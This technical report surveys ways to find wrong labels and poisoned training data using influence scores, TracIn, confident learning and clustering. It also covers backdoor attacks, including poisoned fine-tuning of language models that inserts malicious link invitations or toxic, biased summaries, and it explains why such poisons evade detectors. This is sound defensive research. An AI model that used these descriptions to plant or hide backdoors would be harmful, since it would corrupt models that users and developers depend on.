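George and colleagues tested a broad set of detectors, including self-influence, TracIn, confident learning, the area under the margin, forgetting counts and loss. They trained about three million models, all linear or boosted decision trees, on 19 text and tabular datasets.

They created errors in two ways. In one version, each example had a 30% chance of getting a label drawn at random. Fifteen of the 19 datasets have only two classes, so about half the redrawn labels in those datasets would have stayed correct, leaving about 15% of labels wrong. In the other version, hand-written rules assigned the labels, which concentrated the errors in the kinds of examples the rules handled badly.

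AGRA did best overall, but its results overlapped heavily with those of other detectors, so no method clearly won. AGRA checks whether an example's gradient points in the same direction as the average gradient of a batch of other examples. It is closely related to TracIn but ignores the length of the gradients. Forgetting counts did poorly, perhaps because linear models and boosted trees don't learn and forget the way neural networks do.

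How well a method detected random errors did not predict how well it detected errors made by rules, so method rankings from tests with random flips may not hold on real datasets.

Choosing how much to remove was also difficult. When George and colleagues chose the cut-off using validation data with the same kind of errors as the training data, removing nothing often appeared best, and cleaning brought no improvement. Cleaning usually helped when the validation data was clean, but they question using clean labels only to set a cut-off when one could train on them directly. The detectors also tended to remove too many examples from the smaller classes. Filtering each class separately keeps the classes in proportion, but it did not consistently improve the final classifier.

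*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compared four ways of turning TracIn scores into a ranking, on three image and three tabular datasets. Self-influence was best at finding random label errors. It did worse when errors were rare or affected only one class, especially in models trained from scratch. Adding up an example's influence on all validation examples did worst, because helpful and harmful effects canceled out.

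The class-based score of Nguyen and colleagues did not beat self-influence either, but the test may not have been fair. Myrtakis and colleagues write that they treated high scores as suspicious for every method, whereas Nguyen and colleagues look for the lowest score, which is the most harmful.

Their results on outliers are discouraging. They mixed images of clothing into a set of handwritten digits and gave them a digit label. The network classified these images perfectly, and none of the four scores could pick them out. This is probably a group effect, since each clothing image supports the label of the others. The scores also failed to find images that the experimenters had corrupted with stripes or changes in brightness. A high self-influence score may reveal an isolated outlier, but it is a poor general test for outliers.

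### A direct comparison on the same images

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, a preliminary paper by Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed comparison with confident learning. It also proposes the label-swap audit, a method for cases where only the final model and its training data are available.

The audit takes the gradient $g$ of an example's loss in a few layers, drops the signs and divides by the total size:

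$$q = \frac{|g|}{\lVert g\rVert_1}.$$

This shows where in the network training on the example would change the weights, but not by how much. The audit compares $q$ with the average pattern for each class. It then gives the example the label of the most similar other class and recomputes the gradient. The audit flags the example if the new pattern matches the new class better than the original pattern matched the old one. A cat labeled "dog" produces the internal activity of a cat but the error signal of a dog, so it matches neither class well until it is relabeled "cat".

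The audit uses gradients, but it is not training-data attribution as this report defines it, because it does not estimate how an example changed any prediction. By design, it also discards the gradient's length, which self-influence measures. Its success is therefore not evidence that attribution works. The attribution methods in this comparison are self-influence and TracIn.

Li, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image networks for 40 epochs, until the networks had memorized nearly all the wrong labels. The table gives AUROC for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, averaged over five training runs. "Similar class" means mislabeled examples of a class all get the same wrong label, usually a related class, such as "automobile" for a truck. Food-101N contains photographs of dishes that people found through web searches and labeled with the search term.

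| Data and errors | Wrong labels | Final loss | Self-influence | TracIn | Neighbor vote | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human, majority of three | 8.3% | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.987 | 0.623 | 0.989 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10, human, worst of three | 39.4% | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.934 | 0.758 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 20.3% | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.985 | 0.898 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
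| CIFAR-10, random | 58.4% | 0.757 | 0.734 | 0.842 | 0.885 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, similar class | 20.1% | 0.809 | 0.822 | 0.909 | 0.584 | 0.919 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100, human | 41.3% | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.920 | 0.685 | 0.925 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 60.4% | 0.867 | 0.840 | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-100, similar class | 39.9% | 0.590 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.629 | 0.691 | 0.935 |
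| Food-101N, web | 19.2% | 0.816 | 0.807 | 0.854 | 0.631 | 0.891 | 0.876 |

On CIFAR-10 with human or random errors, confident learning scored between 0.967 and 0.998, and the audit between 0.958 and 0.995. Over all 11 ViT-S datasets with human, web or random errors, confident learning averaged 0.969 and the audit 0.958, a difference that was not statistically significant. Confident learning beat TracIn on all 11 datasets, though sometimes only by a few thousandths.

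Self-influence hardly differed from the final loss. This is expected, because Li, Fan and colleagues computed it as TracIn with a single checkpoint and no Hessian. Their results therefore don't rule out that an influence function with a good curvature estimate would do better, although the low-loss penalty would affect it too.

The loss detects mislabeled examples much better at an early checkpoint. On the worst human labels for CIFAR-10, it scored 0.980 after two epochs and 0.757 after 40. Early loss beat both TracIn and confident learning on the six ViT-S datasets where Li, Fan and colleagues report it. It beat confident learning by at most 0.013, but it needs only one forward pass per example.

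These networks, however, had been pretrained on millions of images and could learn the ten CIFAR-10 classes within two epochs. On the harder food photographs, ViT-S and the other network tested, ConvNeXt-T, still predicted only about half to two-thirds of their training labels after two epochs. A high early loss can then mean only that the network hasn't learned the dish yet. A developer training from scratch would have to wait longer, without knowing exactly when memorization will begin.

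For text, Li, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on four datasets, in nine combinations. Self-influence averaged 0.556, close to chance, and final loss averaged 0.564. The audit averaged 0.723. TracIn did best with 0.760, but its lead over the audit was not significant. They did not test confident learning on text, or the area under the margin or forgetting counts on any dataset.

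### How the type of error changes the ranking

Random errors are easy to find even when there are many of them. In the CIFAR-100 test with 60% random errors, the wrong labels are spread over 99 classes. A held-out model that learned the label frequencies perfectly would give a typical image's true class a probability of about 0.40 and each other class about 0.006. Correct labels are therefore easy to tell from wrong ones, and confident learning scored 0.967.

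Suppose 40% of the images in each class have the same wrong label. The ideal held-out model gives their true class a probability of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.40. There are fewer errors, but the gap between the two probabilities is much smaller, so small mistakes in the model's estimates can reverse their order. Confident learning fell to 0.691 on CIFAR-100, slightly below TracIn's 0.709. Only 56% of the examples it flagged were mislabeled, compared with 95% for the audit.

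Human errors lie between these cases. In the human labels for CIFAR-100, 35% of the wrong labels are for a closely related class, such as another kind of tree. Human errors also tend to fall on images that are hard to recognize. In CIFAR-10H, a dataset with about 51 human labels for each image, Li, Fan and colleagues gave each image the label of one randomly chosen annotator. Of the wrong labels, 62% were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators had picked the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels. Confident learning scored 0.981 here, TracIn 0.962 and the audit 0.900, so the audit's advantage on random and similar-class errors did not extend to this dataset.

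All these methods can miss an error that is consistent enough. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) gives an invented example based on Harry Potter. The training data record whether the Ministry of Magic hired each graduate, and past recruiters discriminated against well-educated applicants from non-magical families. A model that learns this pattern fits the data well, and the biased decisions don't look unusual.

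The method needs outside information, in this case the correct decisions for two further graduates. It searches for the smallest set of label changes that would make a retrained model decide both cases correctly. A human expert then checks those changes. Two trusted cases are far too few to train on, but they can show which part of the data to question.

### Trainings, gradients and checkpoints

The methods differ in what a developer must compute and what they must have saved. The table counts work beyond the original training run.

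| Method | Further trainings | Gradients per example | Checkpoints to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | None | None | Final |
| Early loss | None | None | One early |
| Area under the margin, forgetting counts | None, if recorded during training | None | None, only running totals for each example |
| Neighbor vote | None | None | Final, or a separate pretrained network |
| Confident learning | One per fold | None | None |
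| Self-influence with a Hessian | None | One, plus an inverse-Hessian product | Final |
| TracIn | None | One per checkpoint | Several |
| Label-swap audit | None | Two, one for each label compared | Final |

Using the area under the margin can involve training the model twice. The method adds an invented class that the finished model doesn't need, so a developer will usually want to retrain without it.

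Confident learning requires training several models, but it can take less compute than the original training. Li, Fan and colleagues used four folds, so each model trained on three-quarters of the data, and they trained for 10 epochs instead of 40. Together, the four runs processed about three-quarters as many images as the original training and took about 23 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with roughly half an hour. The audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 images and less than two and a half minutes for all 50,000.

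Another 23 minutes matters little for a small classifier, but a language model that took weeks to train may be impractical to retrain even once. TracIn avoids retraining, but it requires saved checkpoints and a separate gradient for each example at each checkpoint, or 250,000 gradients for 50,000 examples and five checkpoints. A developer who receives a finished model usually has neither the checkpoints nor the training recipe.

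### Choosing a method

If retraining is practical, confident learning is a good default for finding wrong labels. It needs no preparation during the original training, it did well on human and web labels, and it estimates how many labels are wrong. It flags more correctly labeled examples than the audit does (4.6% of the examples on clean CIFAR-100 labels), so it suits a developer who will have people check the results.

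Before starting training, it makes sense for a developer to plan to save a few early checkpoints and record each example's margin. Ranking by early loss may then be enough. TracIn used more checkpoints and far more computation, but was usually no better on the image datasets. It is more useful for fine-tuned language models, where it gave the best results in the only text comparison described here. That comparison did not include early loss, which would be sensible to try first.

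Plain self-influence is hard to recommend when the only thing available is a finished model that has memorized its labels. It was about as accurate as the loss, which is easier to compute, and both were much less accurate than the label-swap audit. However, the audit is new, and the only evidence for it is one preliminary paper by the people who proposed it. If a suitable pretrained network exists, a neighbor vote using its features is another option, though Li, Fan and colleagues did not test this method.

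When annotators probably share a bias or consistently confuse two classes, a small set of trusted labels helps more than a better ranking method. Trusted labels also make it possible to compute test influence. Loss and confident learning can't replace test influence, because they indicate whether a label looks wrong but don't estimate how it affected the model.

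## Why poisoned examples can receive low influence scores

Self-influence can find a mislabeled example because the rest of the data gives its label little support, but backdoor poisons support one another. In the CIFAR-10 corner-grid attack, 500 images carry the same pattern and follow the same labeling rule, so a network that learns the rule fits all of them. Their losses fall and their gradients shrink, so a gradient-based score can rank them below ordinary clean images.

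### How quickly networks learn a backdoor

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the training loss under nine backdoor attacks. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones, and for six of the attacks the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. It fell even faster when the attack was stronger or when poisoned examples made up a larger share of the data. Garima and colleagues used TracIn with a checkpoint from every 30th epoch to find wrong labels. That spacing would miss the short period in which such poisoned examples have large gradients.

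*BackdoorBench* (2024) reports exceptions to this pattern. With BadNets, an early attack that stamps a small patch on images, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on the poisons than on the clean images, though the network still learned the backdoor well. In the settings where it measured gradients, the poisons had larger gradients than clean examples, especially early in training. The poisons' gradients were also more similar to one another in direction, probably because all the poisons pushed the network toward the same class.

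According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), most of the examples with the lowest loss after training are poisoned, but some clean examples have losses just as low, so no fixed cut-off separates the two groups.

### From low loss to a small gradient

The chain rule shows how the loss affects the gradient. Let $a$ be the network's raw output for an example and $\ell$ the loss computed from it. Then

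$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}.$$

The factor $\partial a/\partial\theta$ describes how the output responds to the parameters, and $\partial\ell/\partial a$ describes how the loss responds to the output. With two classes and logistic loss, the size of $\partial\ell/\partial a$ is $1-e^{-\ell}$, which is about 0.5 for a loss of 0.7 and about 0.0001 for a loss of 0.0001. If the outputs for two examples with these losses respond equally strongly to the parameters, the gradient of the lower-loss example is about 5,000 times smaller.

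Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, prove a more general version for models with a single output $a$. Suppose the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex in $a$, and is either symmetric around zero or always decreasing. Then an example with a lower loss always has a smaller $|\partial\ell/\partial a|$. For a decreasing loss, this is because a lower loss lies further to the right on the curve, where convexity makes the curve flatter. The logistic and squared losses meet these conditions.

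With several classes, an example with a higher loss usually has a longer gradient with respect to the outputs, but not always. Suppose a network gives one image's label a probability of 0.50 and one other class the remaining 0.50. It gives another image's label 0.45 and spreads the rest evenly over 99 classes. The second image has the higher loss (0.80 against 0.69) but the shorter gradient (0.55 against 0.71). The theorem also leaves out $\partial a/\partial\theta$, which can differ between examples.

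Influence functions and TracIn both multiply by the training example's gradient, so both lower the scores of examples with low loss. As with memorized wrong labels, the effect is weaker for TracIn because it also uses earlier checkpoints. However, TracIn also multiplies by the test input's gradient, so checkpoints at which the network already fits the test input contribute little to the score.

### The test with frogs, airplanes and handwritten zeros

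Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the penalty on a task that should have been easy. They added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, labeled "airplane", to the 10,000 frog and airplane photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. They then trained 30 small convolutional networks (ResNet9) from different random starting points. For each network, they picked a zero from the MNIST test set and ranked the training images by their influence on how the network classified that zero.

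Frogs and airplanes were chosen because networks trained on those photographs alone split the test zeros almost evenly between the two classes. After training with the 150 added zeros, the networks classified every test zero as an airplane. The added zeros clearly caused this change, so a good attribution method should have ranked them first.

None of the standard methods consistently ranked zeros in the top five. Influence functions ranked frogs highest, although the network had classified the test image as an airplane. The loss on the zeros was typically several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs, and the ratio of their gradient lengths closely followed the ratio of their losses.

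TracIn did best of the standard methods. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried a version that scores an example only at training steps whose batch contained it. This version is closer to the original theory but did worse. The median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third epoch, so two identical zeros could get very different scores depending on when their batches came up. Scoring every example at every saved checkpoint avoids this problem.

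### Comparing the directions of gradients

The remedy that Hammoudeh and Lowd propose is renormalization, which divides each gradient by its length before computing the score. For TracIn this gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{\nabla L(z,w_i)\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},w_i)}{\lVert\nabla L(z,w_i)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},w_i)\rVert}.$$

Normalizing both gradients makes each term the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by the learning rate. The resulting score is called GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity, and is used to trace attacks. For an influence function, normalizing only the training gradient is enough, since the test gradient has the same length for every training example.

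Take a test gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a model with only two parameters:

| Training example | Gradient | Length | Dot product with test gradient | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Clean | (0.5, 2) | 2.06 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The dot product gives the clean example a score 50 times as high as the poison's, even though most of the clean gradient points in other directions than the test gradient. Cosine similarity reverses the order because the poison's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the test gradient.

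On the frog and airplane task, every normalized method ranked the zeros higher than its standard version did, and the top five images were consistently zeros. AUPRC increased by a factor of as much as 25. Since AUPRC can't exceed 1, the method with that gain started at 0.04 or lower. A random ranking would have scored about 0.015.

Normalization also helped when there was no attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd took CIFAR-10 test images that a network sometimes got wrong, removed the training images ranked most influential for each, and retrained. The network misclassified the test image at least as often, and usually more often, when the removed images were chosen by a normalized score instead of the standard one. This suggests that normalized scores are better at finding groups of training images that together influence a prediction.

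### Normalizing each layer separately

A few layers can still dominate the influence score after the whole gradient is normalized. In a ResNet9 with a backdoor, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the first and last layers held only 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the test gradient's norm. A training example whose gradient resembles the test gradient only in other layers could therefore easily get a low score. To prevent this, the layerwise version divides each layer's gradient by its norm.

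Suppose a network has two layers. For both the poison and the test input, the gradient has length 10 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second. The two gradients are perpendicular in the first layer and parallel in the second. The cosine of the full gradients is only 0.0001, but the average of the two layers' cosines is 0.5. However, averaging gives a layer whose gradient is mostly noise as much weight as any other.

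### What normalization throws away

An example with a longer gradient moves the model more. Normalization discards this length, so the score no longer estimates how much an example changed the loss. A clean example that the network fitted immediately, and that hardly changed the parameters afterwards, can get a high score if its tiny gradient points in the right direction.

The gradient's length is often the most useful part of it for finding label errors. Normalization removes the length, and self-influence then gives every training example the same score, because the cosine of any nonzero gradient with itself is 1. Normalization therefore helps only when there is another input to compare with, such as a test input on which the attack worked. A developer looking for both wrong labels and backdoors needs two rankings, one with normalization and one without.

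### Removing one poison or all of them

Normalization corrects the ranking of individual examples, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a group of them. Suppose we train a model on 100 identical poisoned examples that pair a trigger with an output of 1, and no other training example contains the trigger. The model uses squared loss and a mild penalty on large weights, which pulls the output toward 0. With $k$ poisoned examples in the data, the output for the trigger is $k/(k+5.26)$, which is 0.95 when all 100 are present.

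| Poisons removed | Output after retraining | Actual fall | Fall predicted by the influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9495 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 50 | 0.905 | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| 90 | 0.655 | 0.295 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.048 |

The influence function accurately estimates the effect of removing one poison, but its estimate for removing all 100 is 20 times too low. It assumes that every removal has the same effect as the first, when in fact the effect grows because fewer copies are left to keep the output near 1. The last ten removals account for more than two-thirds of the total fall in output. If the system acts on any output above 0.5, a detector with 90% recall would miss ten poisons, which is enough to keep the backdoor working.

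The group effect also contributes to the low-loss penalty. With only one poisoned example in the data, the output would be 0.16, so the example would have a large residual of 0.84 and a large gradient. With 100, each has a low loss and a residual of 0.05, because training on the other 99 also moves the output toward its label.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) measured this underestimation on real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and removed groups of similar examples that made up between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The summed influence scores were usually smaller than the actual effects of retraining without each group, but their rank correlations with those effects were 0.89 to 0.99. They also constructed datasets where this correlation breaks down. The underestimate is largest for groups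 of poisoned examples that other data hardly constrain, like the one in the table.

### Rescaled influence functions

When a model has many parameters, ordinary influence functions can underestimate the effect of removing even a single example. They use the Hessian of the full training set, which includes the example's own contribution. Removing the example removes that contribution and lowers the curvature of the loss, so the parameters move further than predicted.

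Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this. For logistic regression, the correction is

$$\mathrm{RIF}_i=\frac{\mathrm{IF}_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i,$$

where $\mathrm{IF}_i$ is the ordinary prediction for removing example $i$, and $H$ is the sum of the examples' second derivatives (plus any regularization) rather than their average. The number $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the resistance in the example's own direction comes from the example itself. To predict the effect of removing a group, the method adds up the rescaled predictions.

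The $h_i$ sum to at most the number of parameters. With 500 parameters and 50,000 examples, they average at most 0.01, so the correction is usually negligible. When parameters outnumber examples, many examples can each be nearly the only one constraining the model in some direction. If $h_i$ is 0.8, removing the example removes 80% of the resistance to movement in that direction, and the model moves about five times as far as the ordinary formula predicts. Since the correction is never below 1, leaving it out can only make the prediction too small.

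Rubinstein and Hopkins compared both methods' predictions with the results of retraining on five datasets of images, emails and sounds. They trained logistic regressions on fixed features and removed groups of 0.1% to 5% of the examples. They plot the gain in accuracy but don't summarize it in a single figure. The rescaled predictions mostly lay close to the line of perfect agreement, while the ordinary ones typically fell well short of it. On photographs of cats and dogs, ordinary influence functions ranked the groups in the wrong order. The two methods agreed when examples greatly outnumbered parameters or when regularization was strong.

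Rescaled influence functions need little extra computation for logistic regression, so there is little reason to prefer ordinary ones there. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe a simple poisoning attack that the rescaled version detects and the ordinary version misses. However, they tested only logistic regression, and they don't expect the method to be a secure defense.

Rescaling also does little for near-duplicates. In the example with 100 identical poisons, $h_i$ is only 0.0095, because each poison supplies less than 1% of the resistance in their shared direction. Rescaling raises the predicted fall for removing all of them from 0.0475 to 0.0480, but the actual fall is 0.95. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove their accuracy guarantee under the assumption that different examples mostly point in different directions, which fails for backdoor poisons with a common trigger.

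*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples in a group, which is positive when the two change the model's behavior in similar ways. On groups of similar examples, this method predicted the ranking of retraining effects better than ordinary influence functions in all six combinations of dataset and model tested, including one with a ResNet-9. It raised the rank correlation by up to 0.67. Summed TRAK and TracIn scores did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

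However, Heo and colleagues keep the ordinary estimate of how far the parameters move, so their method's estimate would also be far too low for the 100 identical poisons. They didn't test it on poisoned data. If the model is small enough, a developer who suspects a particular group of examples can remove it and retrain, which gives a reliable answer without these approximations.

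## Searching for poisons when no attack has been observed

A developer who has never seen a successful attack has no test input to trace and no trigger to look for, so the search has to rely on some property that separates poisons from the rest of the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no property does this in general.

### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

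In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a photograph of something else, so the hat worked as a trigger. But a photographer who put hats on cats could have produced much the same dataset with no intent to attack. A detector that sees only the data must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

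An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained normally on ImageNet predict "tennis ball".

Many defenses treat poisons as outliers and borrow methods from robust statistics. Those methods get their guarantees by assuming, for example, that the clean data roughly follow a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Detection is still possible, but every detector needs some assumption, and attackers can try to break it. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses by what they assume:

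| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisons form a separate group in a network's features | The attacker designs poisons that blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a known shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisons do not improve accuracy on clean data | Some clean-label poisons do |
| Features that appear in many examples are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

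### Finding the strongest feature

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a hat. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average margin on held-out examples with the feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more such example:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

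A successful backdoor must be strong at some value of $k$. Without poisons, the trigger has no effect on the model's output, so $g(0)$ is low. With all $p$ poisons, the trigger determines the output, so $g(p)$ is high. Therefore $g$ must increase somewhere between $k = 0$ and $k = p$.

To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels, an attribution method that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. It trains many networks on random subsets of the data. For each example $z$, it then fits a linear formula that predicts the output on $z$ from which training examples were in the subset. The coefficient $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much including example $i$ changes the output on $z$. For a group $G$ of $p$ examples out of $n$, the estimated strength is

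$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in G}\Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in G} w_{z,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin G} w_{z,i}\Big).$$

This quantity is large when the members of the group raise one another's outputs much more than other examples do. Finding the backdoor means finding the group whose members raise one another's outputs most, so the group effect that hides poisons from self-influence helps this search.

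Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the detector starts from a random group and repeatedly swaps one member for an example outside the group. Each time, it chooses the swap that most improves the total, and it stops when no swap helps. Because the number of poisons is unknown, the detector tries several group sizes and runs this search 1,000 times for each. Examples that often end up in the final groups get high scores.

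Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight backdoor settings on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. Their scores had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.96. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one setting) and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger, which had ranged from 11% to 76%, rose to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

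These are good results, but they required training 100,000 small networks per setting. When 750 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, removing 5,000 also meant discarding at least 4,250 good ones. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier defense that assumes poisons don't help clean accuracy, was slightly better at restoring accuracy on triggered images in six of the eight settings. The strongest-feature detector was better in the other two, both clean-label attacks.

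The assumption failed in one setting with 5% poisons. Half of these poisons were enough to establish the backdoor fully, so adding one more changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Adding a poison has more effect when fewer are present, as with the 100 identical poisons in the earlier example, so Khaddaj and colleagues switched to subsets containing 30% of the data. The AUROC of the estimated strengths rose from 0.61 to 0.99. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A developer without that knowledge would have to try several subset sizes and train a new set of networks for each.

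The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature also fails if some natural feature is stronger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defense to single out the planted one. This is a fair point about definitions, but a developer who deletes the examples with the natural feature, such as tennis balls, has damaged the model and still has the backdoor. Clean datasets also have a strongest feature, so the detector's top-ranked examples are not evidence of an attack.

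### Unusual directions and small clusters

Two older filters train a network on the suspect data and examine its features, usually the activations of the last hidden layer, one class at a time. They use neither attribution nor gradients.

Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry introduced spectral signatures in 2018. The method subtracts the class average from each example's features and finds the direction in which the results vary most (the top singular vector). It scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction and removes the examples with the highest scores.

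This works when poisons are the main source of variation. If a share $\epsilon$ of the class is poisoned and the poisoned and clean averages lie a distance $d$ apart, the poisons add $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)d^2$ to the variance along the line between them. Suppose $d$ is 5, the variance along that line would otherwise be 1, and the largest natural variance in any other direction is 2. With 10% poisons, the variance along the line rises to 3.25, so the method picks the right direction. The average score is then about 21 for poisons and 1.25 for clean examples. With 1% poisons, the variance along the line is about 1.25, which is less than 2, so the method picks a natural direction, perhaps one that separates dark photographs from bright ones. The corner-grid attack on CIFAR-10 spreads its 500 poisons over ten labels, so they make up 1% of each class.

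SPECTRE, a later version, first rescales the features using a robust estimate of their ordinary variation. This makes that variation about equal in every direction, so a small shift caused by poisons is easier to see.

Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues published in 2018, splits each class's features into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect. It assumes that the poisons form their own cluster and make up less than half of the class. A clean class will also split in two, for instance into dogs indoors and dogs outdoors, so the rule can discard good images.

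Neither filter was reliable in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests. Spectral signatures brought accuracy on triggered images above 80% in three of the eight settings, and activation clustering did so in one. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) found that activation clustering cut the success rate of one clean-label backdoor from 91% to 4% but left three others at 89% or more.

### Scoring fine-tuning examples one at a time

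Clustering needs enough poisons to form a cluster. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid this by scoring each fine-tuning example for a language model from its own gradient. They use the gradient for the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values measure how much of it lies in each of several independent directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest values, scales them to add up to 1 and computes their entropy:

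$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j .$$

The score is 0 if one direction holds the entire total and 1 if all 16 directions hold equal shares. Poisons tend to score higher. Like the label-swap audit's score, this is a gradient statistic, not attribution.

Zhao and colleagues tested four attacks on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. GradSentry detected every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and none of the backdoors worked after filtering. Its F1 scores imply a precision of about 95% or more on three datasets but only 54–58% on WebQA, where many clean examples also had high entropy. Recall stayed at 100% for poison rates from 1% to 90%, while two clustering methods did badly when most examples were poisoned.

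GradSentry proposes that a poisoned example's gradient spreads over more directions because the example has to preserve normal behavior and also teach the response to the trigger. A simpler explanation may be answer length. All four attacks add the same text to the answer, an invitation to click on a malicious link. The gradient is a sum of matrices, one per predicted token, each with a single direction. If training counts only the answer tokens, a three-token answer has at most three nonzero singular values, so its score can't exceed 0.40. Adding the invitation makes the answer longer and raises that limit. GradSentry may therefore be measuring answer length in part, and these results provide little evidence about whether it can detect a backdoor that swaps one short answer for another.

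*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) does use attribution, but against a different kind of attack. The poisoned examples train a summarization model to reverse a document's sentiment, add toxic language, change facts or describe social groups in a biased way. The attack has no trigger, so the model does this on ordinary documents.

The defense first estimates each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean validation documents, using DataInf, an approximate influence function that takes little compute. It then checks the 20% of examples with the largest absolute influence. It flags a summary if its sentiment is the opposite of the document's, if a safety classifier labels it toxic, if it contradicts the source, or if it describes some groups much more negatively than others.

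The low-loss penalty seems to matter less here, probably because these poisons have no trigger. A negative summary of a positive article conflicts with many clean examples, and the model can't easily fit both without a trigger to distinguish them.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the top 20% contained 71–86% of the poisons, depending on the model and the attack. Precision after the second step was at least 84% in every case. Thota and Nilizadeh also report recall of 84–94%, higher than the share of poisons in the top 20% for every model and attack. The second step can only discard candidates, so these figures can't be recall over all poisons. If they are recall over only the poisons that the first step kept, overall recall was about 60–80%.

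The meaning checks also match the four attacks that the experimenters planted, so an attack with another aim, such as leaving one company out of every summary, might pass every check.

### Comparing examples with one another

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, compares training images with a few verified examples and uses neither attribution nor gradient statistics. On CIFAR-10, it assumes that an expert has confirmed two poisons and 20 clean images, two from each class. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, converts images to features in which members of the same class lie close together. For every other training image, SAGE averages the expert's labels, 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, with weights that grow exponentially with similarity. It removes the image if the average reaches 0.5.

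The main tests used clean-label poisons that make a model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger. SAGE found nearly all of them on CIFAR-10, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only half of the 250 poisons. Against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, it reduced success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%, so the backdoors were still usable.

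Getting the first two confirmed poisons may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisons that subtly altered an image and kept its label. The clean examples also need to cover the classes evenly, because SAGE wrongly removed several times as many images when they didn't.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters collections of image-text pairs and does not require confirmed poisons. It relies on an influence argument that a small set of poisons can change a model only if many of them share a pattern and push the model in the same direction. TraceGuard looks for signs of this in the data, without training the model or computing gradients.

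The method uses CLIP, a public model that converts both images and text to features. One measure compares an example's text with the texts of images similar to its own. Others find recurring phrases and check whether deleting a phrase would make the text fit those similar images better. For example, if an attacker attaches the same target phrase to unrelated photographs, the resulting examples will have similar text features but dissimilar image features. Attribution theory motivates the method, but its scores are neither attribution scores nor gradient statistics.

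| Method | Type of score | Data | Share poisoned | Recall | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | Gradient statistic | Question answering | 10% | 100% | Under 1% on three datasets, 8–10% on WebQA |
| Influence, then meaning checks | Attribution plus text classifiers | Summarization | 10% | At most 71–86% | About 2% or less |
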